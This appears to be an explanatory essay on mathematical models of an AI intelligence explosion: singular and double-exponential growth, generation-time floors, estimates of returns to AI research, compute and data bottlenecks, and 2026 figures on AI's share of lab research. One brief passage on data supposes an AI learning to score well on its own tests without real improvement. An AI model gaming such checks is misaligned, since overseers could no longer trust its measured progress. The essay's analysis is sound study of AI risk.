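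The integral covers every level of capability up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range cannot determine whether growth is singular. A feedback loop could behave as if p were 2 while capability rose a thousandfold, then weaken permanently. It could also begin with p below 1 and strengthen later. Ord therefore treats a measured p above 1 as limited evidence for singular growth.

Some functions lie between exponential and singular growth. The best known is

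dA/dt = A log A

The integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which grows extremely slowly but without limit, so A stays finite at every date. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, which makes A a double exponential. For example, a quantity that starts at 10 and squares itself every year reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10^16 after four. Its percentage growth rate keeps rising, so the growth is super-exponential.

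Only a narrow range of feedback loops makes growth faster than exponential without making it singular. Moravec found that a growth rate of x(1 + log x) gives a double exponential, but that squaring the logarithm, or raising the factor (1 + log x) to any power above 1, produces a singularity. Multiplying the rate by a logarithm of the logarithm gives a triple exponential, and each further layer of this kind makes growth faster but not singular.

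### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil preferred double-exponential growth to a true singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he assumes that computer power rises in proportion to knowledge and that computers produce new knowledge in proportion to their power. This gives p = 1 and ordinary exponential growth. He then supposes that the resources people devote to computation also grow exponentially, which makes the growth double-exponential. As evidence, he says computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years at mid-century, and every year by the time he was writing.

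He also derives a similar curve from network effects. He argues that the benefit of a network such as the internet to each of its n users grows with the logarithm of n, so the value of the whole network is proportional to n log n. If knowledge has the same kind of network effect, its growth contains the term A log A. Ord finds this form plausible for AI when the two factors have separate sources. For instance, A researchers might do A units of work, with each researcher's productivity rising as log A because colleagues share their findings. He adds that duplicated work or a shortage of easy ideas could easily push growth out of this narrow range.

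Sandberg questions the first derivation because Kurzweil assumes that spending on computation grows at a fixed exponential rate regardless of knowledge. If new knowledge also raised that spending by making the economy grow faster, the equations would produce a finite-time singularity. Kurzweil rejects a singularity because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. This is a good reason to expect the curve to fail eventually, but it doesn't favour a double exponential over a hyperbola, since a finite world could not sustain either for long.

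### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Twenty years before Kurzweil's book, Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had produced a singularity from assumptions about computer prices. Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, began at the point where machines as able as human computer scientists existed and a large number of them had become affordable. He used three quantities:

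- c, the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines and starting at 1;
- x, the amount of computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1;
- R, the rate of spending on machine researchers.

The community grows as money buys more machines, so dc/dt = Rx. The researchers in turn make computing cheaper, and the percentage rate at which x improves is proportional to c. Solomonoff set that rate so that a community of constant size 1 would double x every four years. Combining the two equations gives

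dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R, where a ≈ 0.173

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, and the model behaves like the case p = 2. An R of 1 means that one year's spending, at the starting price, would buy machines equal to the whole human community. At that rate, the community becomes infinite after about 4.5 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait for the singularity less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from the feedback loop.

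Solomonoff didn't believe in the infinity. He wrote that in science such a result usually means the equations have broken down, and that the doubtful assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. He still thought the effective community could grow at least a hundredfold during the 11 years. To convey what that would be like, he listed a century of inventions and discoveries, from relativity and aeroplanes to lasers and computers, and asked readers to imagine all of them arriving in one year.

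Ord gives a simpler version of the model. Suppose AI researchers take over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. They run on the computers they improve, so they now think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year, the one after that in six months, and so on. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

This simple form assumes that every doubling requires the same amount of work, which has not been true of chips. If each doubling took 1.5 times as much work as the last, each wait would be only a quarter shorter than the one before, and the singularity would come after eight years. If each took twice as much work, the extra difficulty would cancel the extra speed, and computers would keep doubling in speed every two years forever.

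Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, asked how strongly knowledge must improve computers for a singularity to occur. He first assumed that every addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, as when a better algorithm and a better circuit each double the output of the same machine. If people add knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed then grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. When he let computers add to knowledge as well, in proportion to their speed, his model produced a singularity.

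He considered the assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He therefore weakened it in stages, but the singularity was surprisingly hard to remove. Even if total computing power rises only as the square of knowledge, growth still reaches a singularity. If it rises in simple proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential.

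Waiting times make the difference easier to see. Suppose the first step takes two years and the nth generation of machines works n² times as fast as the first. The waits are 2 years, then 6 months, then less than 3 months, and their total never exceeds about 3.3 years, however many steps there are. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the waits are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. A hundred steps then take about 10 years and a million steps about 29 years, and the total keeps growing without limit.

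### Other models in the same family

Sandberg's survey includes models from economics, population studies and urban research, and many of them produce hyperbolic growth from ordinary assumptions. In a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people, who come up with ideas, and better technology allows the land to feed more people. Neither assumption is explosive by itself, but together they make population grow at a rate proportional to its square, which is the case p = 2. In another model, existing knowledge and capital both help to produce new knowledge, and growth is singular if their exponents add up to more than 1 (for example, 0.6 each), even with a fixed population. Economists' models of AI research, including those in which ideas get harder to find, can similarly yield p above 1 once AI does the researchers' work.

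Sandberg's firmest conclusion is that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. He notes that some economists have chosen their equations specifically to prevent this. Two of them declared infinite knowledge in finite time impossible and concluded that only exponential growth was plausible. Sandberg objects that a model need not hold forever to describe growth well for a time.

Other models in the survey show that dramatic change can happen without a singularity, or even acceleration. If machine ability rose at a constant rate from far below the human level, it could seem to make no progress for a long time and then pass through the narrow range of human ability very quickly. At the other extreme, in a model of cities, growth would become infinite if resources allowed, but a shortage leads to collapse unless a major innovation resets the growth. Each innovation delays collapse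 for less time than the last, so innovations must come at an ever faster pace.

Historical data provide little basis for choosing between these models. The hyperbolic model of world population that Thorstad cites stopped fitting the data after about 1970. Theodore Modis collected major turning points in evolution and history, and concluded that complexity was following an S-shaped curve and was about halfway up. Kurzweil plotted the same data and concluded that the rate of change was doubling every decade. Sandberg warns that such lists contain few events, favour recent ones and allow researchers to find the pattern they expect. He cites an equation, based on five data points, in which the dates of "mindsteps" in human thought converge on 2053.

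### When each round takes time

The equations so far assume that every gain feeds back immediately. In practice, an AI system has to design an improvement, test it and often train a successor before the improvement can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and his main result is that it determines whether growth can be singular.

Continuous equations often approximate stepwise processes well. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl of feedback rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. A listener hardly notices such short steps. AI development can involve steps of months or years, and Ord asks what happens to the singularity when the model includes them.

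He starts with rounds of equal length. After each round, capability rises by an amount that depends on its current level:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If f(A) = A² and capability starts at 1, it reaches 2 after one round, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five rounds, more than 3 million. This is roughly double-exponential growth. The continuous equation with the same f and starting value would reach infinity in the time one round takes. The step-by-step version never does, however fast f grows, because only finitely many rounds fit into any period and each adds a finite amount.

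Rounds can also get shorter, as they do in Solomonoff's model. Ord proves that growth is then singular if two conditions hold, and only if both do:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps.
- The gains add up without limit. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

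Without the Zeno condition, only finitely many rounds finish by any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. Without boundlessness, capability stays below some fixed level even after infinitely many rounds. When both conditions hold, the generation times add up to a finite total, and capability passes every finite level before that much time has elapsed.

A singularity requires both that the rounds of improvement take a finite total time and that capability grow without limit. Far exceeding one condition doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the nth round takes 1/n of a month and multiplies capability A by 2^A, which soon gives numbers too large to write down. The length of a round shrinks towards zero, but the total time has no limit, so there is no singularity. Now suppose the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to capability. The rounds are only very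 slightly shorter, but their total time is now just over 100 months. The shrinking gains still add up without limit, so capability becomes infinite at the end of that time.

Singular growth therefore depends much more on shortening the rounds than on increasing the gain from each one. Doubling time, the more familiar measure, obscures this because it combines the length of a round with the gain from it. A loop that doubles capability every second has the same doubling time as one that quadruples it every two seconds. If each round multiplies capability by more than the last, the doubling time can shrink toward zero even though every round still takes six months and growth is not singular.

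Rising growth rates are not a sign of an approaching singularity. Ord imagines capability growing by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If the rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would follow e^(0.05t²), where t is in months, and reach about 1,300 times its starting level after a year. This growth is super-exponential, but capability would still be finite at every date.

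*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives a related proof using a continuous equation with a delay. New AI capability takes a fixed time to become useful research labour, while the growing difficulty of finding new ideas takes effect immediately. Without the delay, the model has a singularity when returns to research are high enough. Any fixed delay, however short, removes the singularity, and capability instead rises to roughly a fixed power of itself during each delay. In Burtsev's model, where R measures whether improvements amplify one another, a delay of τ prevents small gains from compounding faster than a rate of (ln R)/τ, however quickly the laboratory does everything else. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, small gains can double no faster than every six months.

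### A floor under the generation time

These proofs apply to AI only if every important part of the loop has some minimum duration. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* notes that its result doesn't cover a system with a second, instantaneous channel of feedback. Some loops in AI development are already very short. For example, an AI agent can rewrite the software around it, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. Ord replies that such loops cover only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so they would soon run out of improvements if the underlying model stayed the same. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making technology can take decades. AI might greatly shorten all of these times, but Ord thinks it very unlikely that AI could bring them arbitrarily close to zero.

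The LessWrong post *beliefs and position mid 2026* similarly predicts that, without new breakthroughs, current language models will acquire deep skills at the pace of model releases, every few weeks or months, even though they produce text about a hundred times as fast as people. This is one person's judgement, but it suggests a floor to try in Solomonoff's model.

If no doubling can take less than a month, the first five still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so speed reaches 32 times its starting level after 46.5 months. The sixth would take three weeks in the original model but now takes a month. At month 48, when speed becomes infinite in the original model, it has grown only 64-fold in this one. It then keeps doubling every month, which is ordinary exponential growth of about 4,000-fold a year. The table compares other minimum doubling times.

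| Shortest possible doubling | Growth by month 48 | Time to grow a millionfold |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | infinite | just under 48 months |
| One day | about 2,000-fold | just over 48 months |
| One month | 64-fold | about 5 years |
| Six months | 16-fold | 12 years |

Any floor on generation time removes the singularity. A floor of one day hardly changes when a millionfold gain arrives, but a floor of six months delays it by eight years. The length of the floor matters more to people living through the process than whether the growth is mathematically singular. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for the later stage in which models practise on tasks with checkable answers.

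He also warns that even a tenfold speed-up, with no singularity and no change in the shape of the curve, would bring many of the same dangers.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord combines the floor on generation time with a ceiling on capability, which could come from the limits of chips, algorithms, data or intelligence itself. If each round multiplies capability by about the same factor, an explosion would then have four phases:

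1. Human researchers drive progress, and capability grows exponentially at their pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls. Growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches the ceiling and levels off.

In the example with a one-month floor, the super-exponential phase ends within four years, and capability then doubles every month. If the ceiling were a million times the starting level, growth would flatten out after about five years. These results depend on each round multiplying capability. If each round instead adds a fixed amount, capability rises in a straight line once the generation time reaches its floor.

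Economic history may offer a precedent for a shift from one exponential to a faster one. Sandberg reports that the economist Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three exponential modes, roughly matching the hunting, farming and industrial eras. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the first, every 909 years in the second and every 6.3 years in the third, with rapid transitions between them. A single hyperbola fitted the data less well. This supports the idea that an economy can shift to a much faster exponential without heading for infinity in finite time, although three modes are too few to show that a fourth is coming.

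### How the choice of measure can create a singularity

All these models treat A as a number, which again raises the question of what scale to use. Ord works out which conclusions depend on the scale. Suppose one laboratory reports a measure A and another reports its logarithm. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and if A grows double-exponentially, its logarithm grows exponentially. The same growth can therefore be super-exponential on the first laboratory's measure but not on the second's. A singularity would appear on both, because if A becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm.

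This agreement breaks down when one measure has a maximum and the other does not. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, an engineering measure of how long a system runs before it makes a mistake. An AI system that performed one task an hour and got 10% of them wrong would fail every 10 hours on average. If its error rate then fell by one percentage point a month, it would fail every 20 hours after five months, every 50 hours after eight months and every 100 hours after nine months. After ten months it would make no mistakes, and its mean time between failures would be infinite. These failure times form a hyperbola with p = 2, but nothing physically impossible has happened, because reliability has only risen in a straight line from 90% to 100%.

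Ord compares this to an early problem in black hole theory. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description had a singularity at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates he used, unlike the singularity at the centre. Similarly, we can infer little about a system's intelligence from a singularity in its failure time. Such a singularity is also unlikely to drive an explosion, because failure time measures how long a system runs without an error, not how quickly it can improve its successor.

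The warning applies to a widely used index of AI progress from the research organisation METR. The index estimates the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. Ord considers it somewhat like a failure time. The index could go to infinity once a system performed the tested kinds of computer work with perfect reliability, even if it still learned slowly from experience or lacked creativity.

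Recent models of explosive growth often let A stand for computational efficiency instead of measuring intelligence, so a rise in A means more AI labour from the same chips. Ord points out that they therefore describe a labour explosion. Unlimited labour would solve many problems. But current training methods work best where a computer can check the answers, so AI might remain worse than people at work whose quality is hard to judge, even if efficiency became infinite.

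## The software loop and its bottlenecks

A software intelligence explosion would be driven by better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. It has received more attention than other routes because a laboratory can use better software almost at once, whereas new chips and factories take much longer. The loop accelerates if each improvement adds more AI labour than the next one requires.

### The condition for acceleration

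Most analyses start from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, its central equation is

dA/dt = cE^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, E is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers repeating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its pace. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed staff adds the same amount of efficiency every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

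Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, cE^λ/A^β. For this rate to stay steady while A doubles, research labour has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ). A laboratory that relies on people can do this only by hiring more and more of them.

Full automation changes this because chips now supply the labour. AI labour (E) equals the fixed stock of compute (K) multiplied by software efficiency (A), or E = KA. If a laboratory's chips can run 1,000 automated researchers, and better software halves the computation each one needs, the same chips can run 2,000.

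Each doubling of efficiency therefore doubles the labour. Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. When r is 2, the next doubling needs only 1.4 times as much labour to arrive as quickly as the last, so it arrives sooner. When r is 0.5, it needs four times as much, so it arrives later. When r is 1, the extra labour exactly offsets the extra difficulty, and each doubling takes as long as the last.

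Substituting KA for E gives

dA/dt = cK^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent p is therefore 1 + λ − β, which equals 1 + β(r − 1). It is above 1 exactly when r is above 1, so r determines whether fully automated research accelerates. How fast it accelerates also depends on β. With r at 1.4, p is 1.4 if β is 1 and 1.2 if β is 0.5.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, point out a weak step in this derivation. If A measures how efficiently a model runs, doubling A doubles the number of automated researchers. But if A measures training efficiency, meaning how little compute developers need to train a model of a given ability, doubling A produces a better model instead of more copies. Treating the better model as equivalent to twice as many researchers is a further assumption, which they call potentially questionable. Existing estimates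 of r for AI research mostly use training efficiency.

They also estimate how large the first automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would do the daily work of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes that all of OpenAI's inference compute goes to research and that expert-level AI would need no more compute to run than current models. If λ is well below 1, many of these automated researchers would also duplicate one another's work.

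Replacing thousands of people with millions of AI researchers could produce a large jump in the pace of progress even if r were below 1. The pace would then decline from its new level, whereas it would keep rising if r were above 1.

### Estimates of the returns to research

When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this method to compare efficiency gains in several fields of AI with the growth of research inputs, and estimated that r is between 1 and 4. Davidson and Houlden chose a central value of 1.2 in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

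Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, examined computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. They measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each field. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), an earlier study of computer chess by Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, gave a value below 1. Tadepalli (2026) collected most of these figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

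| Source | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Ho and Whitfill's remaining interval, for reinforcement learning, runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Only their interval for language models lies entirely above 1. Language models are the most relevant field, but also the one where growing compute most complicates the estimate. Compute and software improved together for years, so some of the progress credited to better software may have depended on larger training runs. For example, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains at high levels of training compute than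 at low levels. If software progress did depend on larger training runs, r would be lower on a fixed stock of chips than the historical data suggest.

This effect may be large. Tadepalli cites work in which Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of only 2.6 for everything else over the eleven years.

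Other omissions push r the opposite way. Most estimates leave out improvements made after initial training, such as task-specific training or better tools. They also treat a more capable researcher as equal to several ordinary ones, though perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a brilliant one. Counting authors could mislead in either direction, because it misses people in neighbouring fields whose ideas spread, while a broader count would include people who contributed nothing.

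Together, these estimates make r above 1 somewhat more likely than not, but they don't rule out a loop that fades. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, puts the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50%, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation.

### How fast and how far

Chan and colleagues work out what Ho and Whitfill's figures would imply if research were fully automated and nothing else held it back. Averaged across the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so p is about 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, as recent doublings have, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. The calculation gives infinite efficiency after roughly 19 months, which Chan and colleagues reject as physically impossible.

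The 17-month figure depends on λ as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas duplicated effort would make it less than double. Tadepalli's model rules out any λ above 1. If λ is exactly 1, so that duplicated effort doesn't slow progress, and the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, the time until the pace is ten times faster depends on r as follows.

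| r | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Rise in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | 7.6 years | 10^15-fold |
| 1.2 | 3.1 years | a millionfold |
| 1.39 | 1.9 years | about 4,000-fold |
| 1.89 | 1.2 years | about 130-fold |

If λ is only 0.5, the wait at an r of 1.39 increases to more than three and a half years. These figures omit the initial jump from the huge new workforce, which could bring a faster pace much sooner.

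The last column matters because software can't improve forever. Forethought estimates that efficiency could rise by about 12 orders of magnitude, or a trillionfold, before reaching effective physical limits. It assumes that the first AI to match the best human experts would take about 10^29 calculations to train. A human brain uses about 10^24 to learn, so matching its efficiency would account for five of the 12 orders of magnitude, and surpassing it would account for the other seven. With r at 1.07, software would reach this limit before progress became ten times as fast.

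*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* relies mostly on guesswork to estimate the gains possible beyond the level of the brain. In a discussion of the paper, a co-author explained that the team had asked various people how large those gains might be, then asked others to review the answers. The co-author agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulations allowed, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

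A software explosion could also stop early. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software improves rapidly by about three orders of magnitude and then slows, and hardware drives later growth.

### Capability and efficiency

The Jones model assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that the model implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

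Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on those AI can do. People do the rest, but their share shrinks as AI improves. A software explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves quickly, AI needs less and less compute for its own tasks, but the tasks left to people delay the work. If only capability improves quickly, the laboratory has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Suppose AI can write code but can't analyse results. If it could write code with a thousandth of the compute, the human analysts would face a growing backlog. Teaching it to analyse results would remove the backlog, but the same chips would then have to do both jobs.

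Each requirement has its own version of r. Efficiency returns measure how many times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns measure the same thing for the highest research output that unlimited AI labour could achieve while humans still do the remaining tasks. Progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1.

Tadepalli estimated efficiency returns by combining four measures of progress. The most direct is the fall in the inference compute that open models need to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Together, the measures show efficiency rising about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by that of the second (0.92 by 0.86) gives efficiency returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

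No one has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's index of task length. The length of tasks that AI can handle has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli used the spread of human completion times for METR's 96 tasks to calculate that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. About 46% of the growth in task length came from better software rather than more compute. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

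The 60% figure is the least reliable input, because METR chose its tasks for testing, and their mix of lengths may not match that of the work inside a laboratory. But even with the least favourable spread of task lengths in Tadepalli's range, the returns for capability would still be about 1.4 if the other inputs kept their central values, which leaves some room for error.

In this model, efficiency returns can fall very little before they rule out an explosion. They would have been about 1.36 if Tadepalli had used only the measure based on inference prices. With only Gundlach and colleagues' scale-independent gains, they would have been about 0.1, which would rule out an explosion.

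Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different combinations of plausible values. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only represent the spread of published evidence. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations, which is a sturdier result. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing everything else in the model.

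The model also treats superhuman judgement about which research to pursue only as a gain in efficiency on that task, so it would not capture an explosion caused by AI choosing far better research directions than people do.

### Tasks that AI cannot do

A few tasks that only people can do might hold back all the others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of research "taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. An AI that writes perfect code for badly chosen experiments would not add much.

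How much bottlenecks matter depends on whether more work on some tasks can make up for less on others. Suppose AI can do 90% of research tasks and its labour is unlimited. If every project needs all tasks in fixed proportions, the tenfold limit from Thorstad's bottleneck argument applies. With the moderate substitution Tadepalli assumes, the limit is about 370-fold. For example, a laboratory short of human judgement could let AI try many more of its own ideas and ask people to judge only the most promising results.

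The ceiling also rises as AI learns more tasks. A 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, finds that fast enough automation could in principle bring infinite growth in finite time despite such bottlenecks. The result covers automation of both software and hardware research, so it only indirectly supports an explosion from software alone. There are no good data on which research tasks will resist automation longest.

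### Experimental compute

Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, which would stay fixed in a software explosion.

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the economic argument that limited compute would stop the loop. The argument uses a standard formula in which output depends on labour and compute, and a parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. When ρ is below zero, extra labour on a fixed stock of compute pushes output towards a ceiling. With ρ at −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold.

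That ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. If labour and compute have equal weight in the formula, progress can speed up at most twofold when ρ is −1, 32-fold when it is −0.2 and about 1,000-fold when it is −0.1. The feedback would weaken well before progress reached the ceiling, because each addition to the workforce would achieve less than the last. Still, a 30-fold speed-up would fit a year's progress into 12 days, which would count as an explosion in the broad sense.

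History gives some reason to doubt that ρ is strongly negative. The ratio of labour to compute in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude, so under the simple formula, a strongly negative ρ should already have made the scarcer input a severe bottleneck. This argument is weaker if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because those have become much more expensive.

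*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates from data how readily research labour can replace compute, and its two specifications give opposite results. If the relevant input is total research compute, labour can readily replace it, so a fixed stock of chips need not stop a software explosion. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, labour can hardly replace compute, and a software explosion isn't possible.

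Better algorithms do not solve the problem in the second case. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month, each using a hundredth of the compute of a full training run. After efficiency doubles, a full run produces a much better model on the same chips. An experiment that uses a hundredth of the full run's compute needs as many chips as before, so the laboratory can still run only 100 a month, even though it now has twice as much AI labour to propose experiments.

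The dispute therefore depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Such experiments can understate an improvement's value. For example, they would have shown only a fraction of the transformer's eventual benefit. However, researchers already use results from very small models to predict the performance of much larger ones, and automated researchers could improve these predictions. Automated researchers could also design each experiment more carefully, abandon unpromising ones early or look for improvements that need no large experiment. Chan and colleagues conclude that the evidence is mixed.

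More historical data of the same kind may not settle the matter, since labour, compute and the size of training runs all grew together. Ho and Whitfill call for experiments instead in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. One useful test would hold a research team's compute fixed, vary the amount of AI labour, and check whether the improvements the team finds still work at larger scale.

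### Data

Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028, the supply of internet text for training will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Demonstrations by human experts are another important source of training data, but people may be unable to provide useful ones for a system that is better than they are.

Developers have found a way round this in mathematics and programming. A model attempts a problem many times, a computer checks which attempts succeed, and the model learns from the results. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure whether it has improved. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an argument that most algorithmic progress helps models learn more from the same data, so a data shortage would matter less as algorithms improved.

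The method works less well where answers are slow, expensive or hard to check, as they often are in biology. An AI that improved itself using tests run inside a data centre could learn to score well on those tests without becoming much better at anything else.

A shortage of data is therefore more likely to limit an explosion to certain capabilities than to prevent one. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising AI code against a measurable target, from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The loop could accelerate narrow capabilities while broad ones lagged behind. But it would stall if it failed to improve skills that AI research needs, such as judging whether a measured gain is real.

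### Long training runs

Training a leading model takes about three months, and sometimes longer. This is the main delay in the software loop, and Ord's generation time can't be shorter than the training time unless developers can reduce it. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month projection, the ninth doubling of efficiency takes about two weeks. AI researchers couldn't benefit from a new model every two weeks if each one took three months to train.

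Developers have two ways to shorten the wait for a better model. They can improve an existing model through fine-tuning, better tools and other changes that take days or weeks, though Chan and colleagues note that it is unclear how much improvement this can yield. They can also use better training methods to finish training sooner, but those same advances could have been used to make the model more capable instead.

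Even if each training run took three months, progress could be faster than it is today, because each new model could include many more improvements than models do now. To progress ten times as fast, a laboratory would have to raise efficiency about 100-fold between one model and the next, compared with about 1.6-fold over three months today. The automated researchers would have to find all those improvements while still running on the old model.

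## How strong the loop is in 2026

By late 2026, AI was doing much of the day-to-day work of AI research at leading laboratories, while people still chose the goals and judged the results. Most of the figures laboratories publish about this work measure activity, such as lines of code or hours of running time. Activity can rise without speeding up research by the same amount.

### What the laboratories report

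In May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its codebase. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic considers 80% a conservative estimate, because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and the total includes code that other software generates automatically.

This figure doesn't measure how much faster work gets done. If an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day now produces 500, and Claude writes 400 of them, Claude's share is 80%. Those 400 lines might help the engineer finish their main project much sooner, or they might go into minor tools that nobody would have bothered to build before. In October 2025, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed that even a 90% share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value.

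Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. A discussion of an analysis by METR's Thomas Kwa suggests how large the overstatement could be. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding, and every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. If coding took no time, they could spend all their time on the other work and finish twice as many projects, producing twice as much code. An eightfold rise would then mean at least four times as much code per project, or code for purposes that engineers used to ignore.

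Some of the extra work is useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The supervising engineer estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic says this kind of work would not otherwise have happened, so it didn't save four years of labor. *My picture of the present in AI* says that AI-written code is generally sloppier and that often nobody fully understands it, although these problems do less harm in small, self-contained experiments.

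A second Anthropic figure covers research and development as a whole. Chan and colleagues report that the share of this work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into several hundred types. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each type, and a separate Claude model rated AI's involvement from none to full autonomy. In August, AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

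Claude both gathered the evidence and assigned the ratings, so a bias in how it views its own contribution could affect the result. The cut-off also exaggerates change. If AI already did most of a task in March and needed only slightly less help by August, the whole task moves into the 26%. The rise doesn't mean AI did 26 times as much research.

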